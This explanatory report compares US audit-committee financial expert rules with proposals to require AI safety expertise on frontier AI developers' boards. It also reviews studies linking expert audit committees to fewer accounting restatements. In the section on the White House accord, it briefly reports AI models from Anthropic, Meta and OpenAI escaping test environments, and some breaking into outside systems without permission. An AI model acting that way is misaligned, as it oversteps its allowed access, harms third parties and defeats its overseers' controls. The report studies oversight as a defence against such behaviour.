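# Would Requiring AI Expertise on Boards Improve Safety Oversight? Evidence from Financial Experts on Audit Committees

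## What does the law ask of a financial expert on the audit committee?

An audit committee financial expert is a director of a US public company whom the board has judged able to understand and question the company's accounts. The expert sits on the audit committee, the small group of directors that oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the outside auditor. Since 2003, nearly every company that files annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, has had to state whether it has such an expert and, if not, explain why. Congress ordered the rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

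Accounting researchers have spent the two decades since then testing whether companies with financial experts publish fewer false accounts. The financial expert is a precedent for proposals to put AI safety experts on the boards of the companies that train the most capable AI models. How much we can learn from this precedent depends on what the rule required, which was less than the word "expert" suggests.

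### Who checks a company's accounts

Shareholders elect a company's board, which hires and can fire the chief executive, approves large decisions and oversees the executives who run the business. Most board members have other jobs and see the company only at intervals, so the board gives detailed work to committees. At companies on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the audit committee must have at least three members. Under the NYSE manual, the committee must help the board oversee the integrity of the accounts, compliance with the law, the internal audit staff and the outside auditor. Federal rules, in the eCFR's *Corporate governance* section, require the committee to state each year whether it has discussed the audited accounts with management and with the auditor, and whether it recommended them for publication.

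The outside auditor is an accounting firm that examines the company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Because the company pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the executives happy. The audit committee, not the finance chief, therefore has the power to hire and dismiss the firm.

Every member of the committee must also be an independent director, which broadly means someone with no job at the company and no disqualifying financial or family tie to it. Under the NYSE's tests, a director fails if, within the last three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, not counting board fees and pension. Close relatives in senior jobs at the company, recent work on its audit, and large business dealings between it and the director's employer can also disqualify a director. Owning a lot of the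 company's stock does not disqualify a director by itself. The fixed tests also don't cover friendship with the chief executive or owing the board seat to the chief executive's support.

### A reserve that shrank

An example shows how false accounts arise and who might stop them. A manufacturer sells $100 million of goods in a year, all on credit, and spends $85 million making and selling them. Some customers will never pay, so the company has to estimate the loss and subtract it from profit, an entry accountants call a reserve. The controller, who runs the accounting department, looks at past defaults and sets the reserve at $5 million, which leaves a profit of $10 million.

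Investors expect a profit of $12 million. The finance chief asks the controller to reconsider the reserve, and the controller lowers it to $3 million. Profit is now $12 million, although no cash has moved and the company has shipped no more goods.

This is earnings management, the use of accounting choices to move reported profit. Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, described it in 1999 as "using accounting tricks to mask true operating performance". It doesn't necessarily break any rule. If past defaults reasonably support any figure between $3 million and $5 million, a $3 million reserve is aggressive but permissible. If $5 million then goes unpaid, the missing $2 million comes out of next year's profit.

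Now suppose the controller's files already showed that customers owing $5 million had gone bankrupt and would pay nothing. Then the $3 million reserve was wrong when the company published it, and the reported profit was a fifth too high. This is a misstatement, meaning a material error in published accounts, whether or not anyone intended it. When the error comes to light, the company has to publish a restatement, which corrects the old accounts to show a profit of $10 million for that year.

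Several people and controls could have stopped the misstatement. The controller could have refused to make the change. An internal control, such as a requirement that a second manager approve any change to a reserve, could have held it up. Internal auditors, the employees who test such controls, might have noticed the missing approval. The outside auditor might have pulled the bankrupt customers' files, though auditors work from samples and can miss them. Finally, the audit committee might have asked why the reserve fell by two-fifths. The misstatement gets through if the finance chief overrides the control, the auditor accepts the explanation, and the committee hears only that the auditor is satisfied.

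The case for a financial expert rests on that last step. Directors who have never dealt with a reserve may not realize that the number is a judgment. Someone who has set or audited reserves knows that they are among the easiest numbers to adjust when a company is $2 million short, and knows which file to ask for.

Researchers cannot see the file, so they rely on indirect measures. Some count restatements, which record only the errors that somebody caught. Others estimate earnings management from accruals, the part of profit not yet matched by cash. They use a statistical model to predict the normal accruals for a company of a given size and growth, and treat any accruals the model doesn't explain as a sign of manipulation. In the example, the unexplained accruals would ideally be the $2 million, but an honest company with an unusual business also has unexplained accruals.

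### From the Blue Ribbon Committee to section 407

The idea of a designated expert predates the Enron scandal. In September 1998 Levitt gave a speech attacking earnings management, and the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD, which ran the Nasdaq market) sponsored the Blue Ribbon Committee, a panel of eleven regulators, accountants and executives, to recommend reforms. The committee reported in February 1999. According to the Federal Register (1999), it started from the premise that good reporting depends on how boards, audit committees, executives, internal auditors and outside auditors deal with one another.

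Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *Blue Ribbon Committee on Improving the Effectiveness of Corporate Audit Committees* (1999), a law firm's summary from the following month, sets out the panel's ten recommendations. For companies worth more than $200 million, the panel wanted audit committees of at least three independent directors. All of them should be "financially literate", meaning able to read a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement, or willing to learn soon after joining. At least one should have accounting or related financial management expertise, which could come from past work in finance or accounting, a professional certificate, or a comparable background. The panel expressly counted service as a chief executive with financial oversight duties, so a retired chief executive could have qualified as the expert under its standard four years before the SEC wrote its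 own definition.

The panel also recognized that audit committees depend on management and the outside auditor for much of what they know. It recommended that auditors tell the committee how aggressive or conservative the company's accounting was, in addition to whether it complied with the rules. In the example of the shrinking reserve, the directors would learn about the $3 million from that conversation.

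The stock exchanges turned the membership proposals into listing standards, the conditions a company must meet for its shares to trade there. The SEC left this part to the exchanges because, as the Journal of Accountancy explained, it had authority over what companies report to the public but not over how they govern themselves. Companies on the NYSE mostly supported the change, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999), although some wanted only a majority of members to be financially literate, and a number doubted that the package would do much to prevent fraud. The SEC approved the new standards in December 1999. Its fact sheet from that month, *Rules for Enhancing Audit Committee Effectiveness* (1999), lists among them a requirement that one member have accounting or financial management expertise.

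Before Sarbanes-Oxley, companies on the main US exchanges already had to have someone with financial skill on the audit committee, though their own boards decided what counted as financial skill. A study that compares accounts from before and after 2003 is therefore comparing a loose expertise rule with a somewhat tighter and more public one.

Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, required the SEC to make each company disclose whether its audit committee had at least one financial expert, "and if not, the reasons therefor". Congress left the definition to the SEC but told it to consider whether the person understood accounting principles and the work of an audit committee through education and experience as an accountant, auditor, finance chief or controller, or in a similar job. The SEC also had to consider whether the person had prepared or audited the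 accounts of comparable companies, applied accounting principles to estimates and reserves, and worked with internal accounting controls. These criteria are almost entirely about accounting, and they don't include experience supervising people who do accounting.

### How the definition widened

The SEC's first draft, proposed in October 2002, kept close to Congress's list, and only someone with hands-on accounting or auditing experience could easily have met it (SEC, 2002). The final rule of January 2003 kept the same five headings but loosened the requirements under them.

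| The expert's knowledge of | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understands them | Understands them |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Has applied the principles to items comparable to the company's own | Can assess how the principles apply in general |
| Financial statements in practice | Has prepared or audited statements that raise comparable issues | Has prepared, audited, analyzed or evaluated statements of comparable breadth and complexity, or has actively supervised people doing so |
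| Internal controls over financial reporting | Has experience with them | Understands them |
| Audit committee functions | Understands them | Understands them |

One person must have all five attributes. The SEC refused to let committee members meet the requirement collectively, because Congress had written "at least 1 member". The person can have acquired the attributes through any one of four kinds of experience. The first is working as a finance chief, controller, accountant or auditor, or in a similar position. The second is actively supervising someone in one of those jobs. The third is overseeing or assessing how companies or accounting firms prepare, audit or evaluate accounts, as a bank regulator does. The fourth is "other relevant experience", which the company must then briefly list.

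The SEC considerably loosened its proposed definition of a financial expert in response to criticism. When it adopted the final rule, the SEC (2003) reported that the definition had drawn more comment than any other part of the proposals, most of it negative. Small companies said they would struggle to recruit anyone who qualified. Insurers and oil companies faced a particular difficulty because the few people with experience of their specialized reserves tended to work for competitors. Other commenters argued that the rule shouldn't insist on technical skill, because an audit committee oversees accounting rather than doing it and could hire technical help if needed.

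The SEC accepted the practical complaints and much of the argument of principle. It reasoned that investment bankers, venture capitalists and financial analysts read accounts closely and skeptically for a living, and so would be well prepared to press management and the auditor. A committee member needed "both the ability and the determination to ask the right questions". But the SEC would not let each board decide entirely for itself what "expert" meant, because it thought that could amount to abandoning the job Congress had given it.

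The supervision route was the most consequential addition because it let chief executives qualify. The SEC tried to limit it to active supervisors, who had to take part in resolving accounting questions and have expertise at least comparable to that of the people they supervised. Having the finance chief report to them was not enough. A chief executive who ran operations and left the accounting to others would probably not qualify. As written, the standard is demanding, and a chief executive who met it would know a good deal of accounting.

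The difficulty is that the company's own board decides whether a director qualifies. The SEC expected courts to review that decision under the business judgment rule, by which judges generally decline to second-guess directors who act in good faith. The SEC's long explanation of active supervision is in the release that accompanied the rule. The rule itself, which the eCFR still printed with the same five attributes and four routes in August 2026, uses the words "actively supervising" without defining them. The magazine CFO wrote that nearly anyone who had ever touched a financial statement could in theory qualify, and quoted the research director of the National Association of Corporate Directors calling the standard "somewhat loose". The magazine's claim exaggerates how loose the standard is, but only slightly if boards don't follow the SEC's explanation.

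Researchers have since split the financial experts covered by the SEC's label into two groups. Accounting experts have worked as accountants, auditors, finance chiefs or controllers, while supervisory experts qualify by having supervised such people. Studies have found that the two groups differ in their effect on accounts. The annual report names the expert, but an investor has to look up that person's career to know which kind the company has.

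### What the title changes for the person who holds it

The law asks almost nothing extra of a director designated as the financial expert. Many commenters feared that the designation would make that director the obvious person to sue when the accounts turned out to be wrong, and that qualified people would therefore refuse the role. The SEC responded with a safe harbor, a provision that shields people from liability they might otherwise face. Under it, the designation adds no duty, obligation or liability beyond those of any other member of the committee and board. It also doesn't reduce those of the other directors, so they cannot leave the accounts to the expert.

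In the safe harbor, the SEC also made clear that a financial expert on the audit committee is not an "expert" under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section lets investors sue over false statements in the document a company files when it sells securities to the public, and the law has special rules for the parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as the audited accounts. The financial expert's review of a document gives it no special legal standing, and the financial expert does not have to meet a higher standard of care than other directors.

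This probably made recruitment easier, which was its purpose. It also means that any effect financial experts have on accounts must come from what they know and are willing to say. The rule gives the expert no veto, no separate report to shareholders and no access to information that other committee members lack.

### Disclosure in one rule, membership in another

Section 407 is a disclose-or-explain rule. The SEC said explicitly that its amendments did not require any company to have a financial expert. If a company has one, it must name the person and state whether he or she is independent; if it doesn't, it must say so and explain why. The company must decide whether it has an expert, and may not just list its directors' qualifications and leave readers to judge.

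A rule of this kind works by making it embarrassing for a company to admit that it has no expert. Companies told the SEC that such an admission might bring a bad market reaction and make it harder to raise money, and the SEC cited this concern as a reason for widening its definition of an expert. It also expected some companies to recruit a new director, which it regarded as consistent with what Congress intended.

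The actual requirement for financial skill comes from the exchanges. The NYSE manual still uses the 1999 scheme, under which every member of the audit committee must be financially literate or become so within a reasonable time, and at least one must have accounting or related financial management expertise. The board interprets both terms. The expert need not meet the SEC's definition, though a board may presume that anyone who does also meets the NYSE's test. Nasdaq's standard stays close to the Blue Ribbon Committee's language. It requires one member whose job history, professional certificate or comparable background produces "financial sophistication", and a former chief executive can count. An NYSE or Nasdaq company can therefore tell investors that it has no SEC-defined expert and keep its listing, provided someone on the committee meets the exchange's looser test.

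The rules on independence are stricter. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, issued in April 2003, requires the exchanges to refuse a listing to any company that breaks the audit committee requirements of Sarbanes-Oxley, including the requirement that members be independent. The NYSE doesn't require a majority of independent directors on the full board when a company's founder holds most of the votes, but even such a company must have an independent audit committee. Tighter rules on independence and on expertise took effect for most listed companies within about a year of each other, so anyone crediting later improvements to the experts has to separate the effects of the two.

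European law is stricter about what kind of knowledge the expert must have. The EU's Audit Directive, as amended in 2014, requires at least one member of the audit committee at a listed company, bank or insurer to have competence in accounting, auditing or both. National governments can exempt some companies, but a covered company cannot comply by explaining why it has no such member. The directive does not define competence, so a board could presumably interpret the word loosely, but it does not list supervising a finance chief as a way to qualify.

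Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should satisfy themselves that at least one member of the audit committee has "recent and relevant financial experience", and companies that depart from the code must explain why. The word "financial" is broad enough to include bankers and fund managers. The SEC definition doesn't require experience to be recent, so a person who last worked as a controller thirty years ago can be a financial expert in the United States. Separate UK disclosure rules retain the EU-derived test of competence in accounting or auditing, so the larger British companies generally have to meet both requirements.

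The directive and the code also expect the committee as a whole to have competence relevant to the company's sector. The SEC decided not to require such competence of its financial expert, largely because insurers and oil companies feared they would have to recruit from their rivals. The financial expert at an American insurer therefore doesn't need to have worked with insurance reserves.

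## Who oversees safety on AI developers' boards, and what rules are proposed?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No US law is known to require any of their directors to understand AI safety, whereas a financial expert on an audit committee must at least know accounting. The closest thing to a national standard is a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It borrows most of the structure of financial reporting, including the committee of independent directors, but has no equivalent of the financial expert.

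### The White House accord

Six technology executives signed the accord with President Donald Trump: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that the others use. The accord's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That name reflects an order Trump signed the same day, in which he told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

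The AI industry pledge is one page long, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and the parties agreed on it quickly. Zuckerberg started thinking about it at a state dinner only the week before, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). By contrast, the Blue Ribbon Committee took about five months to produce its ten recommendations on audit committees.

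*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), a news agency's account of the accord's text, describes "four layers of controls and audits". Each layer has a close counterpart at any company with audited accounts.

| What each company agreed to have | Its job | Counterpart in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems | Controls over the accounts, such as a second manager's approval of a changed reserve |
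| An internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Internal audit staff |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | The outside auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversee and hear from the people doing all of the above, and make sure staff fix any problems | The audit committee |

Zuckerberg described the plan to reporters in much the same terms, as "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight, with boards independently reviewing what the auditors report (*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026).

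A test of whether a new model can break into computer networks shows how the layers should work together. The developer runs the test on machines with no internet connection, so the model can attack only dummy targets. The blocked connection is an internal control. The checking team should confirm before each test that the block works, an outside evaluator should occasionally try to get around it, and the committee's directors should read both sets of findings. Now suppose an engineer opens a connection to download software and forgets to close it. The checking team may miss this if it inspects only a sample of tests, and the evaluator may not be there that week. If neither notices, the committee will be told that the control is working.

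The signers had reason to worry about this kind of failure. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models got outside their test environments.

### Where the accord departs from financial reporting

Under the accord, the evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is closer to the separate opinion that auditors of larger US companies give on internal controls than to their opinion on the accounts. But a financial auditor compares those controls with a recognized framework that the company didn't write. The accord supplies no such framework, so the benchmark seems to be whatever the company itself intended. A filter designed to catch half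 of all dangerous requests operates as intended if it catches half. If anyone outside management decides whether half is good enough, under the accord it is the board committee.

The committee must be independent, but the accord as reported sets no test of independence like the NYSE's limits on past employment and payments. It doesn't let the committee choose or dismiss the evaluator, as an audit committee can with its auditor, or require anyone to publish the evaluator's findings. It also sets no requirements for what the committee's directors know, so a company could keep its promise without appointing anyone with AI expertise.

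Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it also lacks any means of enforcement, as Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A stock exchange can delist a company that has no independent audit committee, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that never sets up the safety committee it promised. The signers accepted that it might make sense over time to turn the four layers into law. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", as Basu reported, and Zuckerberg said much the same, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology policy center at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

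OpenAI has since begun to use outside evaluators. In November 2026 it brought four research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Accounting regulators spent decades writing rules on these subjects for auditors, but OpenAI wrote its own protocols, and another signer could choose weaker ones.

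### OpenAI's safety committee

Two years before OpenAI signed the accord, it had a board committee of the kind the accord describes. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company building the models. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would be independent and could delay a model's release until it was satisfied about safety. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony.

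Delaware's attorney general wrote the committee's powers into the terms on which the state let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release. Those terms also kept Kolter off the for-profit company's board, although he can attend its meetings and receive the safety information its directors get. The committee still made the final decision on new models in September 2026, including the Astra model OpenAI had just deployed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-posted article on a Chinese news site. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) describes the committee's role similarly.

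The two directors with the most relevant training are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board and the committee on September 9, 2026. Kolter researches machine learning, including ways to bypass AI models' safeguards. Christiano works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model is a threat to its makers. Both men would be AI safety experts by any sensible definition, since they can judge the evidence about dangerous capabilities, model behavior and safeguards. Nakasone's background in computer security equips him to judge some of this evidence, whereas D'Angelo's experience is in running a technology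 company.

Christiano is also an unusually frank critic for a company to recruit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three years, and said he did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce it to an acceptable level. He hoped to offer the committee "expertise and assistance in a critical moment", and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior and results they can verify. His old job at OpenAI would not make him fail the NYSE's independence test, which covers only the past three years of employment.

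A committee like this one relies on the company's staff for most of what it knows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Kolter had not commented publicly on the 2026 incidents when Christiano joined. People outside OpenAI therefore have little way of telling whether the committee knew of the warnings or what it did about them.

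### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. On almost all other matters, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through their own company. Fortune reported both arrangements that month. The founders lose their controlling vote after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. The trust's power has no end date, though an amendment could change it.

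Amodei is one of the company's founders and its chief executive. The founders can outvote everyone else on most questions, but they do not pick most of the directors who supervise him. A director elected by the trust has less reason to feel indebted to the chief executive than one elected by a controlling founder.

The trust has mostly chosen business leaders as directors. It appointed Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February 2026. All three know large technology companies well, and Liddell would count as an accounting expert, but none of them made a career in AI safety. The board's best-known technical expert is Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. Christiano, an alignment researcher,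 was one of the trust's first trustees but not a director, and he left in 2024 for a government job testing AI models.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can decide who sits on its board, including who fills the seats for independent directors. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to shareholders filed in October, reports that holding companies in the Chan Zuckerberg name have about 56.1% of the votes. The notice describes a plan to create a class of nonvoting stock, which Meta could use to raise money and pay employees without diluting Zuckerberg's control. A special committee of independent directors reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it. The Chan Zuckerberg companies then approved it in writing, and no other shareholder's vote was necessary.

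Meta has one board committee whose members must, by government order, know something about the subject they oversee. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook, as Meta was then called. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors who could understand compliance programs and privacy policies. Other independent directors nominate them, and removing them takes a supermajority. The order does not concern frontier AI, but it shows that a regulator can require directors to be both knowledgeable and independent, even on a board that one person controls.

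Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, whose board answers to shareholders. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the shareholder votes in 2025. The board's chair that year was John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University and a computer scientist known for his work on processor design. He has deep technical knowledge, but not of AI safety. In 2024, shareholders rejected a proposal from the investment firm Trillium to add AI oversight to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. The proposal would not have required anyone on the committee to be an expert.

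xAI reveals the least about who oversees safety. SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk runs and controls, bought it in February 2026, so the board with ultimate authority over xAI's models now has rockets and satellites to supervise as well. Nothing in the accord would prevent a safety committee there from consisting of directors whose knowledge is of spaceflight.

### How the companies' own policies scored

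Nine months before the accord, the research group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, the documents in which each explains how it will manage catastrophic risks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The 65 criteria came largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

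Board oversight was one of six parts of the risk governance score, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median score for risk governance was only 20%. But a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 75%, by far the highest such figure among the four main areas. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt existing governance practices from older industries, while methods for measuring AI risks are still under development.

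The scores of the accord's six signers show how far some of them had to go.

| Company | Risk governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Ability to challenge management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

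The internal audit column is the most relevant to the accord, in which OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia agreed to empower an internal team to check their controls. All three companies' frameworks had scored zero on internal audit. The companies did better on having a defined procedure for who decides whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and xAI was one of the two that scored lower.

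The information that reaches directors varied just as much. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and a designated safety officer received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then shared their decisions with the board and the trust. OpenAI's framework sent similar reports to a staff advisory group, which made recommendations to management. Management could decide without the group, which is separate from the board's Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 75% on structured reporting to senior management and the board, and xAI scored zero. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

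These scores measure what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than that. The scoring also involved a good deal of subjective judgment. Still, a director or regulator can hold a company only to its written commitments. Since the scoring, the six signers have promised the four layers, OpenAI has added Christiano to its committee and let assessors into its building, and Anthropic has set out its control structure for investors. The written commitments are stronger than in 2025, but none requires a board to have a particular kind of knowledge.

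### What existing laws ask of boards

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The framework must cover internal governance, but the company decides how that governance is structured and who takes part. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law sets qualifications for directors, and the same seems to be true of Illinois's frontier AI law and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill.

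In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. One way to satisfy the code is to make a board committee, or another independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. This resembles the board committee in the White House accord, except that the EU code is backed by a law. The code doesn't specify what the committee's members must know about AI.

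The main proposals in Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also omit board expertise. Amodei would have Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. These measures rely on outsiders and the state, and they would apply regardless of who sat on the board.

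Scholars have more often proposed a board committee than a rule requiring an AI safety expert on a developer's board. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 specialists about 50 possible safety practices, including a permanent board committee to oversee how a laboratory manages risk. The shareholder proposal at Alphabet is similar. Explicit calls for an expert requirement are hard to find, and no such requirement has become law. The idea is so far mostly an inference from other fields, especially accounting.

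### Three forms an expertise rule could take

The lightest version would require each frontier developer to disclose publicly whether its board includes an AI safety expert, name the person, and explain why if it has none. This rule would follow section 407, which covers financial experts. OpenAI could easily comply by naming Kolter or Christiano. Anthropic could perhaps comply as easily by naming its chief executive, because section 407 requires a company to say whether its expert is independent but does not require independence. The definition of an expert would matter as much as it did at the SEC. If supervising safety researchers counted as expertise, Zuckerberg and Musk might also qualify.

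A one-expert rule would require at least one AI safety expert on an independent committee that oversees the risks of the company's models. The closest equivalent in financial regulation is the EU's Audit Directive, under which most companies must appoint a financial expert and cannot simply explain why they have none. Under such a rule, neither Amodei at Anthropic nor Zuckerberg at Meta could serve as his company's expert. OpenAI would already comply if Kolter and Christiano passed whatever independence test the rule set. The other developers might have to recruit from a small pool of people, many of whom have worked for or advised a frontier developer.

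The most demanding version would be an expert-led rule, which would require either that AI safety experts make up most of the committee or that one of them chair it. The US rules on financial experts have no such requirement. OpenAI's committee would meet the chair requirement because Kolter chairs it. But only two of its five members (the 2024 membership plus Christiano) are clear experts, so it would fail the majority requirement unless Nakasone's security background also counted.

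Stock exchanges wrote the expertise requirement for audit committees, but their rules bind only listed companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", so for now a listing standard would not apply to it. A statute could cover private companies, but it would have to specify which board needs the expert. Google DeepMind and xAI are each part of a much larger business, and an expert on the parent company's board could spend most meetings on other matters, such as advertising or rockets. At OpenAI, the experts sit on the foundation's board, and the chair of the safety committee has no vote on the board of the company that trains the models.

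## Do companies with financial experts on the audit committee misstate less often?

On average, companies with a financial expert on the audit committee misstate their accounts less often than similar companies without one. This pattern appears in the main early studies and in reviews that pool dozens of later ones, though individual results vary. The size of the difference is harder to measure because researchers see only the errors that come to light. All of these studies measure association, so they can't rule out that well-run companies attract experts and would have kept accurate accounts without them.

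### Restating companies and their matches

Restatements are so rare that a random sample of a few hundred companies would contain only a handful. Researchers therefore usually start with companies that restated, match each one with a similar company that did not, and compare the boards of the two groups.

*Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) examined 88 restatements of annual results from 1991 to 1999, none involving alleged fraud. It matched each restating company with one of similar size in the same industry, with the same exchange listing and type of auditor. The restating companies were significantly less likely to have a financial expert on the audit committee, and their committees tended to be less independent and less active. A separate check on 44 companies, some with fraud and some without, gave largely similar results.

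The exchanges did not require financial expertise on the committee until December 1999. The companies in this sample that had an expert had therefore chosen to have one, which is when the selection problem is most serious.

Agrawal and Chadha studied the next two years in more detail in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (2003), a draft of a paper they published in 2005. They searched news databases for restatements announced in 2000 and 2001, leaving out those that only reflected a new accounting rule, a merger or a stock split. Of the 303 cases they found, 159 had complete enough records and a suitable match, which was a company in the same industry that had the closest market value and had not restated in the previous two years.

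Most of these events were serious. In 130 of the 159 cases, the correction reduced the company's profit, and share prices fell by an average of 5.6% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement.

Agrawal and Chadha had reasons to expect that experts would make no difference. Audit committees at the time usually met only two or three times a year, which gave even a trained accountant little chance to find a problem in a large company. An expert might also do harm if the other members left the accounts to that person.

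To find the experts, the researchers read the career summaries in each company's last notice to shareholders before the restatement. They counted a director as an expert if he or she was a certified public accountant or a chartered financial analyst, or had managed a company's finances, for example as finance chief, treasurer or controller. The director also had to be independent, with no past job at the company, business relationship with it or family tie to its chief executive. Most of these directors would be accounting experts under the SEC's later rule. A retired chief executive who had only supervised a finance chief would not have counted, so the study did not test the kind of expert added by the SEC's wider definition.

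| | Restating companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent director with a finance background on the audit committee | 15% | 33% |
| Independent director with a finance background anywhere on the board | 18% | 44% |
| Average share of audit committee members who were independent | 94% | 94% |
| Chief executive also chaired the board | 64% | 62% |
| Company's own finance chief sat on the audit committee | 2% | 10% |

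The matched companies were more than twice as likely to have an expert on the committee. The two groups were almost identical in committee independence, which seems to contradict Abbott and colleagues. But more than half the committees in each group were fully independent, so there was little variation to study. The result doesn't show that a committee made up of the chief executive's friends and former employees would have done as well.

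The last row is odd because a finance chief who helps to oversee the finance department's work has an obvious conflict of interest, yet this arrangement was more common at the companies that did not restate. US listing rules have since barred it. Agrawal and Chadha raise the possibility that these finance chiefs gave the committee information it would otherwise have lacked. The difference may also be due to chance, since the percentages amount to 16 companies in one group and three in the other. It was no longer statistically significant once Agrawal and Chadha took other features of the board into account, whereas the difference in expertise remained significant.

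### From a coefficient to a probability

A simple comparison of percentages could mislead if restating companies also differed in size or profitability. Agrawal and Chadha therefore used a matched-pair regression, which can adjust for such differences. Exactly one company in each pair restated, and the regression estimates how well the differences between the two predict which one did.

With a single characteristic, the formula is:

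probability that company A is the one that restated = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

Here d is company A's value for the characteristic minus company B's, b is the coefficient the regression estimates, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the characteristic is having an expert, a company's value is 1 if it has one and 0 if it does not. With several characteristics, the products of b and d are added together.

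If the two companies are alike in every measured respect, then d is 0, e^0 is 1, and the probability is 1/2, so knowing about their boards is no better than guessing.

If company A has an expert on its audit committee and company B does not, but they are otherwise alike, the difference d is 1. Agrawal and Chadha estimated a coefficient of −0.94 after adjusting for the number of employees and profitability. The chance that company A is the one that restated is therefore 1/(1 + e^0.94), or about 28%. This is 22 percentage points lower than the 50% chance if neither company had an expert.

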